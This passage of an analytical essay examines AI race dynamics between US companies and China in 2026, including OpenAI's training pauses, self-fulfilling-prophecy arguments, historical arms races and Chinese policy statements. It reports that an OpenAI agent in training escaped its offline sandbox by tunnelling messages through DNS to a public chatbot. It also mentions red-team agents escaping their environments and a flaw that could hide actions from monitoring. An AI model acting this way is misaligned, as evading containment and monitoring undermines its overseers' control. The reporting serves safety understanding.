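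Some people saw the pause as a competitive move. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) made it sound like a contest of nerves. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI safety, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models. OpenAI may also have wanted to reassure its staff, regulators or future shareholders. The incident and the evidence about Astra are documented, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much these other considerations mattered.

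The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI had given an agent in training a search task and access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent looked for another way out and reached a public chatbot by sending messages through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. After the chatbot correctly told it the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert (Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026)).

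The agent did no known damage, but OpenAI had relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet when it argued that the training was safe. It therefore paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

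OpenAI had said in advance that it would end the pause after proof that it had closed the gap and further attempts to break its defences. It is therefore less likely to have resumed simply because rivals were catching up, although competition may have influenced how much testing it considered enough. Outsiders had reason to want more testing. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

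The changes continued after the pauses ended. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. In November it wrote that it was still slowing its releases and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when more time was needed to meet the company's standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

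### What slowing down cost

These events are evidence against the strongest form of premise 3, that any company that slows down loses its place. The two pauses lasted a total of about 25 days. Mozilla estimated that the best American models were 4.4 months ahead of the best open-weight ones, more than five times as long. OpenAI could therefore stop for 25 days without losing its lead over Chinese developers. Its largest run was stopped for longer, so the true delay was greater, but OpenAI has not said by how much.

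OpenAI had no such lead over Anthropic, which Karpf judged to be beating it at the time, but it paused anyway. That pause is harder to explain under premise 3 than one by a company far ahead, though OpenAI may have expected Anthropic to spend time on similar precautions after its own incidents. Nobody has yet seen what a leading company would do if it needed a year to make a model safe while a close rival kept going. Anthropic's policy suggests that it would not promise to wait.

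The record on premise 4 is mixed. OpenAI's pauses did not stop AI development, and in August PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with a competitor that was speeding up. But the futility claim requires more than that. The agent that escaped in September was OpenAI's, and no competitor would have run it on OpenAI's systems if OpenAI had stopped. A developer that prevents an accident in its own laboratory makes the world safer even if every other laboratory carries on.

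In this case, one company's restraint also spread to others. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators within a day of Anthropic's commitment, and the White House accord encouraged other companies to do the same. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down, so this does not show that companies would copy a long pause. In November, Amodei called for legislation instead of relying on them to do so. It would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

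## Does talk of a race create the race?

Trump and Amodei both talk publicly about competing with China, and Chinese officials answer them. Critics of the racing argument think such talk helps create the rivalry it describes. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this process a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money. Merton used the term only for beliefs that are false at first and come true because people act on them. If China was already racing when Americans began to say so, they were right, though their talk could still have made the race worse.

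### How a belief in a race can come true

Belief in a race can create one without anyone lying. Suppose a government comes to believe that a rival is racing to build a weapon. It spends more on its own version and keeps the work secret. The rival notices the spending but can't see what it is for. As in any security dilemma, it prepares for the worst and starts its own programme. When the first government finds out, it concludes that it was right all along.

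Talk can start a race if the rivals are in a stag hunt, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. It makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for a stag hunt, a country does best to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three. If alarming speeches lower its estimate from 50 to 25 per cent, it will start racing, and its rival will then do best to race as well.

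Richardson's equations illustrate how much of a false belief can come true. In the first example above, two countries settle at one unit of arms each. Suppose A always thinks B has one unit more than it does. Both countries arm further, until A has 1.67 units and B has 1.33, so a third of A's mistake has come true. If both reacted one and a half times as strongly to each other, the same mistake would raise B's arms by 1.29 units, which is more than the mistake itself. But if B ignored A's arms, B would add nothing, however frightened A was. Showing that talk created a race therefore requires evidence both that the talk caused alarm and that the rival responded.

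Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, applied this worry to AI in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018). They distinguished three dangers: talking about a race, running one, and somebody winning it. They thought the talk alone could make people less willing to discuss safety openly or work together across borders, and could set off a real race. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good instead. But they acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announced aim of leading the world in AI.

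Moore's law is a more peaceful example of a forecast that people helped to make true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies came to plan by it, and from the 1990s they published shared roadmaps so that their suppliers would know what materials and machines to have ready, and when. Moore later called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

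However, a shared forecast can only speed up what is already possible. The doubling of transistor counts slowed in the 2010s, and Intel released some generations of chips years late, even though the whole industry still wanted to keep up with the forecast.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law as a template for predicting technological progress in general. In 1993 Vinge added a social reason to expect superintelligence, arguing that people would stop at nothing to build it first. Fisher and Severini point out that believing AI will transform society creates this pressure. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary product has much less reason to fear coming second.

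### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The American effort grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. But in 1942, as the Americans were preparing to build on an industrial scale, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists continued a small research programme and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

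The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the bomb work in Britain because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944, learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and left the project before the year ended. He is often described as the only scientist who left it for reasons of conscience. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but the work continued after that fear was gone. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), Rotblat recalled that some scientists stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

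Germany never responded, so this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Its physicists knew so little about the American project that some of them, in British captivity, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The Americans were guarding against Germany, which had dropped out of the race, but their secrecy gave a clue to the Soviet Union, which had not yet properly begun its own bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British programme.

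The missile gap fits Merton's definition better. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence analysts soon thought the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, the analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

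Kennedy kept building missiles anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known the Soviets' plans. He also said the Soviet buildup was partly a response to the American one.

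But exaggerated fear explains only part of the missile race. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with what later happened, and found that after the missile-gap scare, forecasters had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built whether the Americans built or cut back. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want more missiles, including the humiliation of withdrawing from Cuba.

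### How American companies promoted a race with China

In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with Lu, Snell and Shakeel Hashim in a study of how American technology companies have promoted the idea of an AI race with China. One of the four described the findings in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The four date American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

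Companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government, including by jogging through Tiananmen Square.

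The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise it, took up the theme on a larger scale. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included other industry insiders. In 2021 it warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. People who had worked for the commission or for think tanks close to it helped design these controls.

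The third case is Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Wang had told Congress that the country that put new technology into its armed forces fastest would win.

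People have used the same story to ask for different policies. Zuckerberg wanted less regulation, while the commission wanted more public spending and strict new trade rules. Nvidia lost a large part of its Chinese market because of the chip controls, so talk of a race affects companies in the industry differently. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is right, many people repeat the story because it helps causes they already had.

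The study makes a good case that companies spread the idea of a race and often gained from it. It does not show that politicians would have been calm without them, since China had published its ambitions. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article's criticism includes this foundation, which it counts among those that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

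The study also argues that Americans have misread China's priorities. Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing, gave some support for this in June 2024, when he wrote in *Situational Awareness* that China could become competitive "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He was therefore urging the United States to race towards AGI when, by his own account, its main rival did not yet see the point of doing so. His forecast about China was one that American action could help to make true.

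Wang has since changed his emphasis. In November 2026, as Meta's head of AI, he warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. He urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Inevitability in Congress

Talk of a race also affects which rules seem possible. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses who overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach examined how participants described AI's past and future, and how they used these stories to argue for some kinds of regulation and against others. Participants dismissed the alternatives for reasons ranging from infeasibility to anti-Americanism.

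Leach draws on Winner's older case of a tomato-harvesting machine developed by researchers at the University of California, which helped large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on the machine, many people dismissed the critics as enemies of technology, and the workers' losses were never properly considered. Leach sees a similar danger with AI, arguing that a few powerful people at a small number of companies chose to build very large general-purpose models, and that calling the result inevitable hides that choice.

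The hearings are good evidence of what senators heard, but not of what persuaded them. Industry witnesses also did not simply oppose regulation. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. A company can treat a technology as inevitable and still want rules for it, especially rules it can easily meet.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) focuses more on the argument that safety rules will make a country lose the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters treat each month gained as worth more to national security than removing any danger through oversight. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined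 to overtake the United States by 2030.

Abiri grants for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. It would do so only if three assumptions held:

- a lead gained by deregulating lasts;
- safety rules slow innovation a great deal;
- going faster without them makes the country safer overall.

Abiri answers the first claim by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safeguards for speed may therefore lose its advantage within months while the danger remains. Abiri answers the second by arguing that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and the third by arguing that weak oversight would make a country less safe. It would first make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then put biological weapons within reach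 of small groups, and finally encourage countries to deploy AGI they cannot control.

The reply to the second assumption is the least secure, because much of the research behind it is about environmental regulation, and a rule that suits car makers may not suit AI developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that safety measures would barely reduce the American lead and might even help it. That is plausible for testing and monitoring, but not for a long pause. The first reply also fails if AI starts to improve itself so fast that even a lead of a few months is decisive.

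Abiri's title describes the self-fulfilling mechanism in law. Each government relaxes its rules because it expects the other to, which confirms the other's expectation. So far this has happened only in part. China has regulated AI for years, largely to protect the Communist Party's control, so American companies are wrong if they suggest that their Chinese rivals face no rules. American politicians have also resisted pressure to deregulate at times. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

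### What China says it wants

China seems to want to lead in AI for its own sake, which suggests that American talk did not create the whole rivalry. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for pacing, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), Chen had called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

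Chen's words were a little less pointed. In Cowhig's translation (2026), he described AI as the "main arena" in which countries compete over technology and as a new field of rivalry between great powers, without naming the United States in that passage. In *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, a Chinese-language newspaper article from 世界新聞網, he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, softens the phrase to "a key area". American readers got the most hostile version and foreign readers of China's own press the mildest, a small example of how reporting can make a rival sound more or less threatening than he was.

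Even so, Chen saw AI as a contest. He wanted China to mobilise the whole nation's resources for it and rely on its own technology. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* notes that he saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. He named two American AI systems as new threats to China's cybersecurity. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in 世界新聞網, took this as a signal that Beijing would not compromise its political security for an international safety agreement. But Chen also called for regulation and guardrails, which TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* presents as an attempt to prevent a new arms race.

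Chinese developers are open about wanting to catch up. Researchers at the leading laboratories told The Wall Street Journal that they were still months or more behind the Americans, and some considered an existential threat a distant concern. In July Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.AI, told employees that the company would work for the next two years on AI that can improve itself, and would spend billions of dollars on what he called "extreme safety governance". Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that by November another Chinese company, Moonshot, had a model that scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. Moonshot had removed dangerous material about hacking from the model's training data, so it had not dropped every precaution in order to catch up.

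Mint also reports that Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released its first Mythos system, which finds security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.AI said in August that it had. China was clearly responding to what an American company had built, and would have had reason to do so even if no American had mentioned a race.

American export controls have also provoked a response. In the party-journal article *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) admits that China is often in the awkward position of a "chaser" and still depends on foreigners for advanced training chips. But Yang argues that outside pressure can stimulate innovation, and that blocked supplies push China to develop its own chips and software. The self-fulfilling mechanism predicts this response. A Chinese writer would also want readers to believe this about the controls, which The Wall Street Journal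 considers one big reason why American laboratories are ahead. The controls may have both slowed China down and made it more determined.

A country can want to catch up with a rival while pursuing a different goal. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks the United States is in a sprint for superintelligence while China is running a marathon. China's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through industry, health care, schools and government, much as Ding would recommend. But Tang's plans for self-improving AI suggest that some Chinese companies are now joining the sprint.

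### The *Qiushi* warning

Chinese officials take the danger more seriously than their foreign ministry suggested when it described American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers described. The country's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might one day compete with humanity for control.

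In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considered this the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* notes that Chen's essay two months earlier had not mentioned human extinction. This may mean that official thinking had changed, or only that a security minister and the editors of a theory journal have different concerns.

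The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In July, a commentary on its website, Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, had drawn the opposite lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. It blamed the attack on American neglect of safety and insisted that the answer was to govern AI better, never to refuse to develop and use it. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* contrasted China's steady progress with the American debate over "whether to arbitrarily slow AI development".

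These statements suggest that the Chinese government fears losing control of AI but intends to keep developing it. The same is true of many people in Washington. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though neither side gave much detail. If the *Qiushi* article reflects the leadership's view, China considers an AI disaster worse than American advocates of racing usually assume, and the rivalry is more likely to be a stag hunt. Talk would then matter a great deal, because each side's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do.

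### How much the talk explains

Fear of China did not start the competition between American companies. Altman wanted to build AI before Google, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted other American developers. China's ambition to lead also came before most of the American campaign. Its 2017 plan came a year after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players, a victory that made a strong impression in China. The two countries would probably be competing in AI today even if no American company had promoted a race.

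Talk of a race seems to have influenced how the two sides competed more than whether they started building. It helped to justify the chip controls, the Pentagon's larger AI budget and resistance to safety rules. The chip controls then gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust American proposals for restraint, and the foreign ministry dismissed those proposals as a Cold War tactic. The talk may therefore have made an agreement harder to reach.

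Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much American statements influence its decisions. Historians could reconstruct the missile gap because the American estimates and some Soviet records eventually became public. For AI, the most useful evidence would be dated records of Chinese funding decisions and the reasons officials gave for them at the time. Funding that followed American speeches and export controls would support the self-fulfilling account, but if it followed new American models, as the push to match Mythos did, the technology itself would be the more likely cause.

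Researchers could test the first half of the mechanism much sooner. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, but the researchers did not vary what players heard about their opponents beforehand. In another experiment, researchers could tell some pairs that most people race and others that most people hold back, then compare how the two groups play.
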